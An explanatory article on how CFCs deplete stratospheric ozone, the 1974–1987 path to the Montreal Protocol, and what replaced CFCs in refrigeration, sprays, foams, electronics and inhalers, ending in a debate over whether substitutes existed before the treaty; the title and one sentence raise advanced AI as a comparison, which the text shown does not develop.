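# CFC substitutes, the Montreal Protocol, and whether advanced AI has a comparable substitute

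## How did CFCs damage the ozone layer, and what did the world agree to do?

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are stable compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. For more than half a century, manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and solvents. Chlorine from these gases reached the upper atmosphere and destroyed ozone there. Under the Montreal Protocol, a treaty adopted in September 1987, countries agreed first to halve their use of CFCs and later to end it. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering. NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, reported that the long-term trend was still on track, although weather had made that year's loss greater.

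The ozone layer is the part of the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 km up, where ozone, a molecule of three oxygen atoms, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Even near the layer's peak, there are only a few thousand ozone molecules for every billion molecules of air, according to NOAA's *Twenty Questions and Answers About the Ozone Layer* (2022). All the ozone overhead would form a layer about 3 millimetres thick if it were brought down to the ground. When the ozone layer thins, more ultraviolet light reaches the surface, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts, weakens the immune system and damages crops. Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, cite an American government estimate that full compliance with the Montreal Protocol would prevent more than 280 million cases of skin cancer in the United States and about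 1.6 million deaths from it.

### Why industry wanted CFCs

Early refrigerators ran on ammonia, methyl chloride or sulphur dioxide, all toxic and some flammable. Chemists developed the first CFCs around 1928 to replace them. The new gases cooled efficiently, did not burn, had low toxicity and stayed stable when heated. Companies soon found other uses for them and invented half a dozen more, which they sold as cleaning solvents, aerosol propellants and blowing agents, the gases that put the bubbles in foam. By the 1960s, according to Willi and colleagues, the CFC industry was worth $8 billion in the United States alone. Sprays such as deodorant and hair spray, which were among the least necessary uses, accounted for about 58 per cent of CFC sales in 1976.

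### How one chlorine atom destroys thousands of ozone molecules

CFCs suited a kitchen because they hardly react with anything, and the same property made them dangerous higher up. In NOAA's *How do emissions of halogen source gases lead to stratospheric ozone depletion?*, the sequence starts at the ground. A CFC that leaks from a refrigerator meets almost nothing in the lower atmosphere that will break it down, and it does not dissolve readily in rain. It accumulates, and winds spread it around the globe. Rising air over the tropics eventually carries it into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to split the molecule. For CFC-12, the common refrigerant, the first break is:

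CCl₂F₂ + ultraviolet light → CClF₂ + Cl

The free chlorine atom then enters a cycle of two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, of which the upper stratosphere has a supply because ultraviolet light constantly splits oxygen and ozone. The two oxygen atoms pair off and the chlorine is free again. Adding the two lines together gives the net effect:

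O₃ + O → 2 O₂

Chlorine cancels out of the net reaction because it is a catalyst, meaning it speeds the reaction without being consumed. Each cycle removes an ozone molecule and a free oxygen atom that could have joined an ordinary oxygen molecule to form more ozone.

Chlorine would have done little damage to the ozone layer without catalysis. According to NOAA's measurements, the chlorine entering the stratosphere peaked in 1993 at 3,660 parts per trillion, or fewer than four atoms per billion molecules of air. Near the peak of the ozone layer, that meant roughly one chlorine atom for every thousand ozone molecules. If each atom had destroyed only one ozone molecule, the loss would have been around a tenth of one per cent. But according to NOAA's *What are the chlorine and bromine reactions that destroy stratospheric ozone?*, one chlorine atom at middle or low latitudes can destroy thousands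 of ozone molecules before it reacts with another gas and the cycle stops.

Such an interruption is usually temporary. The chlorine ends up in hydrogen chloride or chlorine nitrate, which chemists call reservoir gases because they store chlorine in a form that does not attack ozone. Later reactions can release it again, so a single atom may destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere. After several years on average, the air carrying the chlorine sinks to the lower atmosphere, where rain washes it out.

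Natural sources also supply chlorine to the stratosphere, about 17 per cent of the total in 2020. That contribution has stayed fairly constant, so it cannot explain the ozone loss that began in the late twentieth century.

### Why the loss is worst over Antarctica

CFCs and other long-lived gases reach the stratosphere in similar amounts over both hemispheres, but the severe seasonal loss known as the ozone hole appears over Antarctica. NOAA's *Why has an “ozone hole” appeared over Antarctica* begins its explanation with the cold. The stratosphere is normally too warm and dry for clouds, but in the dark polar winter the air cools below about −78°C, and thin clouds form from nitric acid and water. Particles of pure water ice form at about −85°C.

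Hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate react on the surfaces of these cloud particles, which converts their chlorine back into chlorine monoxide. Such reactions barely proceed otherwise. Chlorine monoxide's share of the available chlorine rises from a small fraction to more than half. It stays high partly because strong winter winds circle the pole and largely seal off the air inside. The largest cloud particles also sink, removing nitric acid whose breakdown products would otherwise bind the chlorine again.

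Then the sun returns. Loose oxygen atoms are scarce in the polar stratosphere at that season, so the two-step cycle runs slowly, but with so much chlorine monoxide about, a different one takes over:

ClO + ClO → (ClO)₂

(ClO)₂ + sunlight → ClOO + Cl

ClOO → Cl + O₂

2 × (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂)

The net result is 2 O₃ → 3 O₂, and the cycle does not need free oxygen atoms. It starts when two molecules of chlorine monoxide meet, so doubling the chlorine monoxide roughly quadruples the rate. A related cycle pairs chlorine monoxide with bromine monoxide, whose bromine comes partly from halons, a family of fire-extinguishing gases. Together the two cycles can remove 2 to 3 per cent of the ozone a day. The low spring sun gives enough light to drive them but too little short-wavelength ultraviolet to make new ozone.

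The Arctic has the same clouds for one to four months in most winters, compared with about five months in the Antarctic. Arctic air is warmer and mixes more with air from farther south, and in some years the Arctic loses little ozone.

### Lifetime and ozone depletion potential

Atmospheric lifetime is one of two measures chemists use to compare gases. It is the time natural processes take to remove or convert about 63 per cent of a gas. The figure follows from exponential decay. If a constant fraction disappears each year, the share left after *t* years is e^(−t/τ), where τ is the lifetime, so about 37 per cent remains after one lifetime. CFC-12 has a lifetime of 102 years, so about two thirds of what escaped in 1987 is still in the air in 2026.

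Ozone depletion potential is the ozone loss caused by a kilogram of a substance, relative to a kilogram of CFC-11, which therefore scores 1. Scientists calculate it by using atmospheric computer models to compare continuous emissions of equal mass. The current values below come from NOAA's *What emissions from human activities lead to stratospheric ozone depletion?*. The treaty has its own fixed list, with some different values.

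| Gas | Formula | Lifetime (years) | Ozone depletion potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | CCl₃F | 52 | 1 |
| CFC-12 | CCl₂F₂ | 102 | 0.75 |
| CFC-113 | CCl₂FCClF₂ | 93 | 0.82 |
| Halon-1301 | CBrF₃ | 72 | 17 |
| HCFC-22 | CHClF₂ | 12 | 0.038 |
| HFC-134a | CH₂FCF₃ | 14 | 0 |

HCFC-22 is an HCFC, a CFC-like compound that also contains hydrogen. The hydrogen makes it react in the lower atmosphere, so most of the gas breaks down before it reaches the stratosphere, and its ozone-depletion score is about a twenty-fifth of CFC-11's. HFC-134a is an HFC, and HFCs contain no chlorine, so its score is zero even though it lasts slightly longer than HCFC-22. Halon-1301's score is 17 because it contains bromine, which destroys ozone about 60 times as effectively as chlorine, atom for atom.

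The hazard came from one physical mechanism, in which long-lived gases carried chlorine or bromine up to the ozone layer and released it there. Scientists could test each step in the atmosphere. They measure CFCs in air samples, and they track ozone and chlorine monoxide from the ground and from satellites, balloons and aircraft. NOAA reports that the stratosphere contains enough reactive chlorine and bromine to account for the observed ozone loss. Because the chlorine in CFCs did the damage, chemists could look for substitutes without it. Removing the chlorine did not guarantee that a substitute would cool a refrigerator safely and at a tolerable price, and many HFCs turned out to be strong greenhouse gases.

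### From the 1974 warning to the 1987 treaty

The political response took thirteen years, with a long pause in the middle.

- **June 1974.** The chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned in the journal *Nature* that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone through reactions with chlorine as the catalyst. Few people reacted at first. Later that year the two called for a ban on CFCs in cosmetic and convenience sprays, arguing that the possible harm was grave enough to justify acting early.
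- **1977–78.** After consumer boycotts, the United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays, with exceptions for essential uses such as medical ones. Canada and a few Nordic countries also acted. Most of the world did not.
- **Early 1980s.** Public concern faded. Research went on, but growth in the other uses of CFCs offset what the spray bans had saved, as Willi and colleagues recount.
- **March 1985.** Governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. They promised to cooperate on research and measurement and to take appropriate measures, without setting numerical limits on any chemical.
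- **May 1985.** Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that ozone over the Halley Bay research station had fallen in successive Octobers since the early 1970s. They suggested CFCs as the cause. Satellite data soon confirmed the loss and showed that it covered a large region around the South Pole.
- **September 1987.** Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol.

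The ozone hole surprised even scientists who accepted the 1974 theory. Projections at the time showed no noticeable depletion until around the middle of the twenty-first century. Researchers worked out the role of polar clouds only after the British team had published.

Delegates from 55 states and the European Economic Community took part in the Montreal conference, which adopted the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (UNEP, 1987). The treaty required each party to hold its consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then reduce it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. For halons, it required only a freeze, from 1992. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and weights each gas by its ozone depletion potential, so a tonne of a more destructive gas uses up more of a country's allowance.

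The schedule let developing countries with low consumption delay their cuts by ten years. The parties could also cancel the final step to 50 per cent if two thirds of them, accounting for two thirds of consumption, voted to do so. The preamble named the elimination of these substances as the ultimate objective, but in September 1987 no country had bound itself to cut by more than half.

On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, according to InforMEA, the United Nations' portal for environmental treaties. Two more countries signed before the end of the year, which is why some histories give 26 countries and others 24. The total had reached 46 when the signing period closed in September 1988. Every later member joined by accession or succession, procedures that bind a state without its signature. Popular accounts often confuse the number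 of countries that signed in 1987 with the number that belong to the treaty now. The *Montreal Protocol* timeline from Citéco, the economics museum in Paris, gives the correct 1987 figure but counts 196 countries as having "signed" by 2009. The treaty entered into force on 1 January 1989 and now has 198 parties, including the European Union, by InforMEA's count. It is one of the few treaties that every country has ratified, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025).

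Within a few years, the agreed cut of half became a full phase-out, and new chemicals replaced CFCs in many of their uses. It is harder to settle whether the substitutes made the phase-out possible or the other way around. Willi and colleagues argue that industry could have replaced a large part of its CFCs with technology already available in the mid-1970s. But according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), the treaty's controls "stimulated the development of replacement substances", at least in the case of HCFCs and HFCs. People who hold up the ozone case as a model for other hazards, including advanced AI, tend to skip this question and say that a ban was possible because substitutes existed.

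## What replaced CFCs in each of their uses?

No single substance replaced CFCs in all their uses as refrigerants, propellants, blowing agents and solvents. Some users switched to a drop-in substitute, which does the same job in the same or nearly the same equipment. Others chose a not-in-kind substitute, which meets the same need in a different way, such as a pump spray instead of an aerosol can. Many also cut waste.

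Each use required different properties. In a refrigerator, a liquid absorbs heat as it evaporates inside the cabinet, and the vapour is then compressed so that it condenses outside and releases the heat. The refrigerant must boil well below freezing, at a pressure a small compressor can handle, and circulate for years without corroding the pipes. A propellant must keep the pressure in the can steady until the can is empty, and it must be safe for people to inhale. A blowing agent must turn to gas while the plastic is still soft, and in insulating foam it must also stay in the bubbles and conduct heat poorly. A solvent must dissolve grease without damaging nearby plastic parts, then evaporate without leaving residue. CFCs met all these requirements and were also nonflammable.

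### Changing the molecule

CFC-12 is a carbon atom with two chlorine and two fluorine atoms attached. Putting hydrogen in place of one chlorine gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32:

CCl₂F₂ (CFC-12) → CHClF₂ (HCFC-22) → CH₂F₂ (HFC-32)

The arrows compare the molecules and do not show a manufacturing route. Adding 90 to the number in a compound's name gives three digits that count its carbon, hydrogen and fluorine atoms, in that order. For example, 12 becomes 102, which means one carbon, no hydrogen and two fluorines, and 22 becomes 112, which means one carbon, one hydrogen and two fluorines. Chlorine atoms fill the remaining bonds on the carbon atoms.

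Hydrogen shortens a molecule's life because of the hydroxyl radical (OH), a reactive fragment that sunlight and water vapour constantly produce in the lower atmosphere. Hydroxyl barely touches a carbon atom bonded only to chlorine and fluorine, but it can pull off a hydrogen atom:

CHClF₂ + OH → CClF₂ + H₂O

What is left of the molecule then falls apart in the lower atmosphere, and rain removes most of the chlorine. Some HCFC-22 still escapes upward, and the lifetimes in Burkholder, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2022), in *Summary of Abundances, Lifetimes, ODPs, REs, GWPs, and GTPs*, an annex to the latest full scientific assessment of ozone depletion, show how much. Loss rates add, so

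1/τ = 1/τ(lower atmosphere) + 1/τ(stratosphere)

HCFC-22 has a partial lifetime of 13 years in the troposphere and 120 years in the stratosphere. With a little uptake by the oceans, its total lifetime is 11.6 years, so about 10 per cent of it (11.6/120) breaks down in the stratosphere. For CFC-12 the share is 99 per cent (102/103).

The same annex gives a formula for estimating ozone depletion potential:

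ODP = (n/3) × (f/f₁₁) × (τ/τ₁₁) × (M₁₁/M)

Here n is the number of chlorine atoms in the molecule, f is the fraction of its chlorine that it releases in the stratosphere, τ is its lifetime and M is its molecular mass. The subscript 11 marks the values for CFC-11, which has three chlorine atoms. For HCFC-22, the terms other than f multiply to about 0.12, so the published value of 0.038 implies that it releases its chlorine about a third as readily as CFC-11. HFCs contain no chlorine, so n and the whole product are zero, and only slight indirect effects on ozone remain.

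The more hydrogen a molecule has, the more easily it burns, and HFC-32 is mildly flammable. It also boils at about −52°C, compared with −30°C for CFC-12, so it runs at pressures that equipment built for CFC-12 could not withstand. Chemists therefore turned to HFC-134a, a molecule with two carbon atoms. According to AIHA's workplace safety guide *1,1,1,2-Tetrafluoroethane* (2025), it boils at −26°C and does not burn. Because HFC-134a is a strong greenhouse gas, manufacturers have since moved to HFOs, newer fluorinated compounds with a carbon double bond. Hydroxyl attacks the double bond, so the molecule lasts days instead of years.

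| Compound | Formula | Lifetime | Ozone depletion potential | Flammability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | CCl₂F₂ | 102 years | 0.75 | Does not burn |
| HCFC-22 | CHClF₂ | 11.6 years | 0.038 | Does not burn |
| HFC-134a | CH₂FCF₃ | 14 years | 0 | Does not burn |
| HFO-1234yf | CF₃CF=CH₂ | 12 days | 0 | Burns weakly |
| Isobutane | (CH₃)₂CHCH₃ | 7 days | 0 | Burns readily |

The figures for CFC-12, HCFC-22 and isobutane come from Burkholder and colleagues, and the lifetime of HFC-134a comes from NOAA. The 12-day lifetime of HFO-1234yf comes from *Fluorocarbon Molecules environmental properties and main applications* (2024), a table by the European fluorocarbon producers' association (EFCTC), which takes it from the UN climate panel. "Burns weakly" covers a wide range of conditions. According to EFCTC's *Toxicology and Safety*, a hot surface ignites refrigerants of this class only above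 800°C, though that is the industry's own summary of the evidence.

Chemists had known many of these molecules on paper for decades. But Dugoua (2023) points out in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* that they still had a great deal to learn about how toxic the molecules were and how they behaved under heat and pressure. Firms then had to adapt them to each use.

### Sprays and foams

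CFCs were easiest to replace in spray cans. SC Johnson, an American maker of household products, switched to hydrocarbon propellants such as propane and butane soon after the 1974 warning. Gillette and others also sold pumps, roll-ons, sticks and creams. The fullest account is *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). Stephen Andersen organised many of the later replacement projects at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), so the paper has first-hand detail and reflects his pride in the results.

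Hydrocarbons cost much less than CFCs but are flammable. Factories in the United States and Canada had to install gas detectors and forced ventilation, while Mexican firms filled their aerosol cans in open-air buildings where the wind dispersed any leak. Because hydrocarbon cans weigh less, Mexican customers suspected that the valve had leaked, and the government ran advertisements to explain that each can held more product than before.

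GAO's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1989), a report by the US Congress's audit office, attributes a 95 per cent fall in American production of CFCs for sprays to the 1978 ban, economic circumstances and public concern. In 1987 sprays still accounted for more than a third of the worldwide use of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by ozone depletion potential. European spray makers denied that alternatives were available even though, as Andersen and colleagues note, European products sold in the United States were already free of CFCs.

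CFCs were easier to replace in foam packaging than in some other foams. Makers of cups, egg cartons and fast-food boxes needed a gas only to puff up the plastic, and HCFC-22 was already on the market. After a public campaign against foam packaging, the industry pledged to stop using CFC-11 and CFC-12 by the end of 1988. The EPA helped secure quick approval of HCFC-22 for food packaging, and the companies agreed to switch to hydrocarbons as soon as they could do so safely.

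CFCs were harder to replace in insulating foam because the gas in the bubbles does much of the insulating. GAO found that the alternative insulation on sale in 1989 wasted more energy than foam blown with CFCs. According to Willi and colleagues, German manufacturers announced that December that they could halve the foam's CFC content without losing insulating performance. Producers later replaced the rest with HCFC-141b, HFCs and hydrocarbons such as cyclopentane. Andersen and colleagues complain that the treaty's expert committee on foam compared foams with each other and neglected mineral wool and fibreglass, which need no blowing agent.

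Some readily available alternatives were also hazardous. The EPA had listed more than two dozen common industrial chemicals that could technically replace CFCs, including methylene chloride, a suspected carcinogen that foam makers already used, and carbon tetrachloride, which damages the liver and depletes ozone.

### Cars and refrigerators

Car air conditioners leak refrigerant through their hoses and around the compressor's shaft, and garages used to vent the rest before a repair. As a first remedy, the EPA, carmakers, garages and the safety tester Underwriters Laboratories spent about a year developing a machine that recovered and cleaned the refrigerant, CFC-12. It roughly halved emissions from servicing, according to Willi and colleagues. Carmakers required their dealers to use the machines, and sales passed $2 billion within a year.

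Replacing CFC-12 with HFC-134a meant changing other parts of the cooling system. Some compressor oil travels round the circuit with the refrigerant. Mineral oil dissolves in CFC-12 and returns to the compressor with it, but it hardly mixes with HFC-134a, so it would collect in the cold part of the circuit and the compressor would run dry. Engineers therefore adopted synthetic oils, mostly polyalkylene glycols in cars and polyol esters in refrigerators. These oils absorb water, so the drying agent had to change too. Manufacturers also chose new rubbers for the seals and less permeable hoses. These changes were fairly easy to include in a new car's design but harder to make to an old car.

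The carmakers jointly announced that they would adopt HFC-134a as soon as they could get it, though regulators had not yet approved it and nobody produced it commercially. Andersen and colleagues think this promise gave chemical firms the confidence to build plants. Newer cars mostly use HFO-1234yf.

Many refrigerator makers also switched to HFC-134a, but hydrocarbons soon became an alternative. In 1992 the environmental group Greenpeace commissioned DKK Scharfenstein, a struggling East German manufacturer later renamed Foron, to build a refrigerator cooled by a mixture of propane and isobutane. Greenpeace called the design Greenfreeze and let anyone copy it. Other German manufacturers warned of fires but later adopted hydrocarbons themselves. A household refrigerator needs only a few tens of grams of isobutane, in a sealed circuit, and designers keep switches and other spark sources away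 from places where leaked gas could collect.

Isobutane is now the usual refrigerant in new household refrigerators in Europe and much of Asia. The US EPA did not approve it for that use until 2011. Andersen and colleagues write that the treaty's refrigeration committee was at times biased against hydrocarbons and slow to see that engineering could make a flammable gas safe. Andersen co-chaired the panel that oversaw the committee.

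Supermarket cabinets and home air conditioners need far more refrigerant, and most manufacturers preferred nonflammable gases for them. Producers often blended gases to get the right properties. HFC-32 burns, for example, but HFC-125 suppresses flames, and an equal mixture of the two became a common refrigerant for home air conditioners. By the end of 1989, researchers at DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had filed 20 patents on HFC refrigerants, the trade paper ACHR News reported in 2002. The company introduced its first products in 1991 and was making eight blends by the end of 1994.

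### Electronics

Electronics companies found their own replacements before the chemical makers had one to sell. Before soldering parts to a circuit board, factories apply flux, which cleans the metal so that the solder sticks. Flux leaves a residue that can corrode the board, and factories washed it off with CFC-113. American military specifications were part of the obstacle to replacing it. They called for CFC solvents, and the EPA had to work with the Defense Department to revise them so that contractors could use anything else.

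In January 1988, after a year of research, the telephone company AT&T announced a water-based cleaner made with terpenes, oily compounds from trees and fruit. AT&T said it was equal to CFC-113, and Willi and colleagues report that it could replace half of CFC-113 use within a year. AT&T and the Canadian firm Nortel then founded the Industry Cooperative for Ozone Layer Protection with the EPA, through which competing companies shared solvent technology. The computer maker Digital Equipment gave away its patented water-based process in April 1990.

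Members of the cooperative also developed no-clean soldering, in which the flux leaves so little harmful residue that the board doesn't need washing. Part of the idea came from Ford's engineers in São Paulo, who had made a flux from local plants that was less corrosive after heating than the usual pine-based one. Both methods were not-in-kind substitutes.

The large companies then pressed their suppliers to switch. An American law required labels on products made with ozone-depleting substances, and electronics firms argued that they could not trace thousands of small components. The EPA quietly agreed not to apply the rule to them. In return, the companies told suppliers that they would buy only parts certified as ozone-safe and would pay more for them if necessary. In Thailand, members of the cooperative found that factories making exports for multinational companies accounted for 80 or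 90 per cent of the use of ozone-depleting solvents. The companies pledged to stop using the solvents in Thailand within a year of stopping at home.

The chemical industry's own candidates for replacing CFC-113 were HCFC-225ca and HCFC-225cb. Producers added them to their shared testing programme later than compounds meant for refrigerators and foam, and by then many electronics firms no longer needed a solvent of that kind.

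### How much went to new chemicals?

By 2017, according to Andersen and colleagues, HFCs had replaced ozone-depleting substances in about 15 per cent of their former uses, and HFOs were replacing some of those HFCs. Not-in-kind technology, containment (less leakage and more recycling) and doing without accounted for the other 85 per cent or so. The paper does not break that 85 per cent down, and a later passage attributes all of it to not-in-kind solutions.

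The 15 per cent figure is also a poor measure of drop-in substitutes because it counts only fluorinated chemicals. A hair spray that uses butane or a refrigerator that runs on isobutane does the same job in nearly the same equipment, yet both fall within the other 85 per cent. The figure covers halons and other controlled substances as well as CFCs, and it doesn't account for how hard each use was to replace. Sprays were a large use and easy to replace, which lowers the fluorinated share. Even so, the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that industry exchanged one family of gases for another.

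Price partly explains why new fluorocarbons did not replace all CFC use. In 1987 a team of experts assembled by the EPA estimated that the new fluorocarbons would cost three to five times as much to make as CFCs, while containing and recycling CFCs would be cheaper and quicker. Halon users had even simpler ways to save, since about 90 per cent of halon emissions came from testing equipment and training firefighters, and most of the electronics that halon systems protected could rely on water sprinklers and off-site copies of the data instead.

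### How rival companies tested the new compounds

Where new fluorocarbons did replace CFCs, they had to be shown to be safe to breathe, and a small change to a molecule can greatly affect its toxicity. HFC-134a and HCFC-133a differ by a single atom, fluorine in one and chlorine in the other. HCFC-133a caused tumours in the reproductive organs of rats, and DuPont dropped it in 1987 along with HCFC-21 and HCFC-31.

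GAO describes three tiers of tests. The first two, which cover a single exposure and repeated exposure over weeks or months, together take up to a year. The third covers lifetime exposure, looking for cancer and for harm to fertility across generations, and takes several years. ICI, the British chemical company, said in 1988 that testing would delay its substitutes by at least five years.

In January 1988 more than a dozen American, European and Japanese companies announced that they would share the toxicity testing of CFC substitutes through the Program for Alternative Fluorocarbon Toxicity Testing, or PAFT. Derelanko, who managed toxicology at Allied-Signal, one of the sponsors, explained in *Toxicity Testing of Alternatives* that they did so partly because the compounds and suitable laboratories were scarce. Nobody yet produced the compounds in bulk, and making enough for a long study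 sometimes cost more than the study. Few laboratories could run long inhalation experiments, and several compounds would have needed testing there at once. A joint programme could also satisfy regulators in many countries with one set of tests.

Each company's process left different trace impurities in the product, so a list of them could reveal that process to rivals. An independent accounting firm therefore merged the companies' lists before the toxicologists saw them. The toxicologists then set limits that every producer's gas had to meet.

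PAFT began with HFC-134a and HCFC-123, the leading candidates to replace CFC-12 and CFC-11. The tests covered the effects of single large exposures, genetic damage, birth defects, fertility, cancer over an animal's lifetime, and harm to wildlife. High concentrations of CFCs can make the heart oversensitive to adrenaline, and people had died after sniffing spray cans. To check the substitutes for the same danger, researchers exposed dogs to each gas, injected adrenaline and watched for irregular heartbeats.

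When Derelanko wrote, the programme had run more than 100 tests in more than 15 laboratories, at a cost of $3 million to $5 million per compound and about $25 million in all. The results gave no reason to rule out the intended use of any of the five compounds then being tested, though HCFC-123 would need a stricter workplace exposure limit than CFC-11. The programme later added three more compounds. By late 1995, according to *Industry's cooperative effort to test the health and safety*, a summary of the results, all 17 major producers had sponsored the programme and it was virtually complete. Its chairman had predicted in 1988 that it would take five to seven years.

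The companies that hoped to sell the compounds paid for the tests, and American regulators had made little use of their power to check them. Most of the candidates were already on the official inventory of existing chemicals, so producers could sell them without a safety review. When the EPA asked seven domestic producers for their test plans and results, two did not reply. GAO urged the agency to use its legal authority to require the studies.

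A companion programme, the Alternative Fluorocarbon Environmental Acceptability Study (AFEAS), examined how the compounds would affect the environment. Fifteen producers paid for it, and 52 scientists worked on it. They reviewed the evidence on how much each of eight HCFCs and HFCs would deplete ozone and warm the climate, whether it would add to smog, how it would break down and whether the products would be harmful. Mario Molina, who with Rowland had issued the 1974 warning, wrote the review of how the compounds absorb ultraviolet light. Experts and reviewers met in Boulder, Colorado, in May 1989 to agree on conclusions, and the papers form an appendix to the World Meteorological Organization's review for governments, *Scientific Assessment of Stratospheric Ozone* (1989). AFEAS could move faster than PAFT because it mostly assessed existing measurements and ran computer models, and did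 not have to wait for lifetime animal studies.

### Asthma inhalers

Inhalers took the longest to switch from CFCs. A metered-dose inhaler uses a burst of propellant to carry a fixed dose of medicine into the lungs, so patients breathe the gas in directly, often several times a day for decades. Drug companies replaced the CFCs with HFC-134a and a related compound, HFC-227ea. After PAFT's tests, further groups of companies tested the gases again as ingredients of a medicine. HFC-134a "can now claim the accolade of being the most tested chemical ever used", according to Zephex's *Toxicology Data for HFA 134a and HFA 227ea* (2020), though Zephex is a brand of the propellant, so this is a seller's claim about its own product.

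In metered-dose inhalers, the propellant was also part of the drug formulation. The additives that kept particles of medicine evenly spread in CFCs did not dissolve well in HFC-134a, and companies had to reformulate the drugs and redesign valves and seals. Each new version then needed its own clinical trials and approval. Dry-powder inhalers were a not-in-kind alternative that relied on the patient's breath to draw in the medicine, but young children and people having a severe attack may not breathe in hard enough to use them. Governments meanwhile let inhaler makers keep using CFCs under essential-use exemptions. American regulators approved the first CFC-free metered-dose inhaler in 1996, and the last CFC inhalers left the American market at the end of 2013.

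## Were the substitutes ready before the treaty was signed?

The usual account of the Montreal Protocol depends on whether companies had substitutes for CFCs before September 1987. If they did, governments only had to make companies use them; otherwise, governments set a limit that nobody yet knew how to meet in full. Historians and economists have argued over this since the early 1990s, partly because some use "available" to mean a compound that chemists had made, while others mean a product that a refrigerator factory could order.

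A substitute can reach five stages of readiness:

1. Known in principle: chemists or engineers can name a compound or method that ought to do the job.
2. Made in the laboratory: they have made it, measured its main properties and found at least one way to produce it.
3. Shown to work in use: it has run in real equipment for long enough to expose leaks, corrosion and wear.
4. Shown to be safe: tests of its effects on health and the environment, and of its fire risk, have found nothing that rules out the intended use.
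5. Sold at scale: customers can buy as much as they need from a working factory.

Companies often work on the third and fourth stages together, and a substance can be at different stages in different uses. In 1987 American homes already had air conditioners that ran on HCFC-22, but manufacturers of refrigerators and car air conditioners would have had to develop new equipment to use it in place of CFC-12.

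### The case that substitutes were ready

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in 2007 that American manufacturers "had already initiated a transition to safe CFC-alternatives" and that an international agreement was therefore largely in their interest. The *New York Times* wrote in 2002 that the treaty succeeded in large part because substitutes "were readily available". Dugoua quotes both and attributes a similar view to the economist Geoffrey Heal (2016). The claim also fits economists' models in which countries sign a treaty only when it costs them little.

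The question came up again in 2011, in an argument about climate policy. Matthew Nisbet, a communication scholar, wrote in a report that in the ozone case "technological alternatives were already available", and that this let policymakers act without a strong scientific consensus. Writers around the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian think tank that favours investment in technology over limits on emissions, held similar views, and the institute published an essay by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. titled *New Technologies Preceded Regulations in Saving Ozone*. The online magazine Grist then printed a rebuttal by Edward Parson, whose book *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) is the standard history of the case. Pielke replied in *The Technological Egg and Regulatory Chicken* (2011).

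Pielke's evidence concerned DuPont, which held about a quarter of the world market for CFCs. The company identified HFC-134a as a possible replacement in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. It applied for more than 20 patents on CFC alternatives "immediately before and after" the signing. In 1988 the head of its Freon division, which made the CFCs, spoke of "a billion-pound market", probably meaning pounds of gas, not money. Pielke concluded that DuPont backed regulation largely because it saw a business opportunity, which substitutes alone had created.

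The 1980 patent puts HFC-134a at the second stage. A process patent covers one way of making a compound, and a company can get one without a factory, a refrigerator that runs on the gas or evidence that people can safely breathe it. A reader made much the same point in a comment on *lost in ozone again* (2011), a blog post that compared the two sides: "There is a difference between a chemist and a chemical engineer." Pielke's figure of 20 patents includes applications from both before and after the signing, and the remark about the market dates from the following year.

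In Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* (2012), Pielke granted that the threat of rules "certainly helped motivate the search" for substitutes. He also cited the political scientist Karen Litfin, who described a chicken-and-egg problem in which companies would not develop substitutes without regulation, and many people thought governments would not regulate without "the promise of substitutes". In *The Real Lessons of Ozone Depletion* (2012), Pielke wrote more bluntly that "innovation preceded a treaty".

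Pielke also argued that, by Parson's chronology, DuPont had started work no earlier than 1986 and had viable substitutes within three years, which would make the problem "technologically trivial" and even less useful as a guide to climate policy. But Parson had described several years of research in the 1970s, and he put the start of the important advances in early 1988. Pielke was still partly right, because chemists knew from the beginning which family of molecules to search, and that made the task much easier than it might have been.

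An unnamed reader who had been a lawyer for a car-repair trade association in 1987 wrote to Pielke, recalling that lobbyists knew before the Senate voted on the treaty that substitutes existed, would cost more and would probably cool less well. The industry expected to cope. The recollection is plausible, but the United States ratified the treaty only in April 1988, so what lobbyists knew before the vote is weak evidence of what delegates knew in Montreal the previous September. The recollection is also consistent with a substitute that chemists had made but nobody had yet tested for long.

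### What DuPont had found by 1980

Parson writes that as soon as Molina and Rowland published their warning in 1974, any competent chemist could list a couple of dozen similar compounds that would do less harm to ozone. These were HCFCs and HFCs with one, two or perhaps three carbon atoms. Over the next few years, laboratories at DuPont, ICI, Allied, Atochem and a few other producers confirmed that they could make these compounds and measured basic properties, such as how the vapour pressure changes with temperature, which determines whether a gas will work in a given refrigerator.

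DuPont publicly resisted regulation. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) is the fullest account of its behaviour and draws on help from DuPont officials. The company and others in the industry paid $3 million to $5 million for academic research on the ozone theory, and DuPont asked Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years for the results. In 1975 it pledged to stop making CFCs "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". It spent much more on its search for alternatives, some $70 million in the second half of the 1970s according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005).

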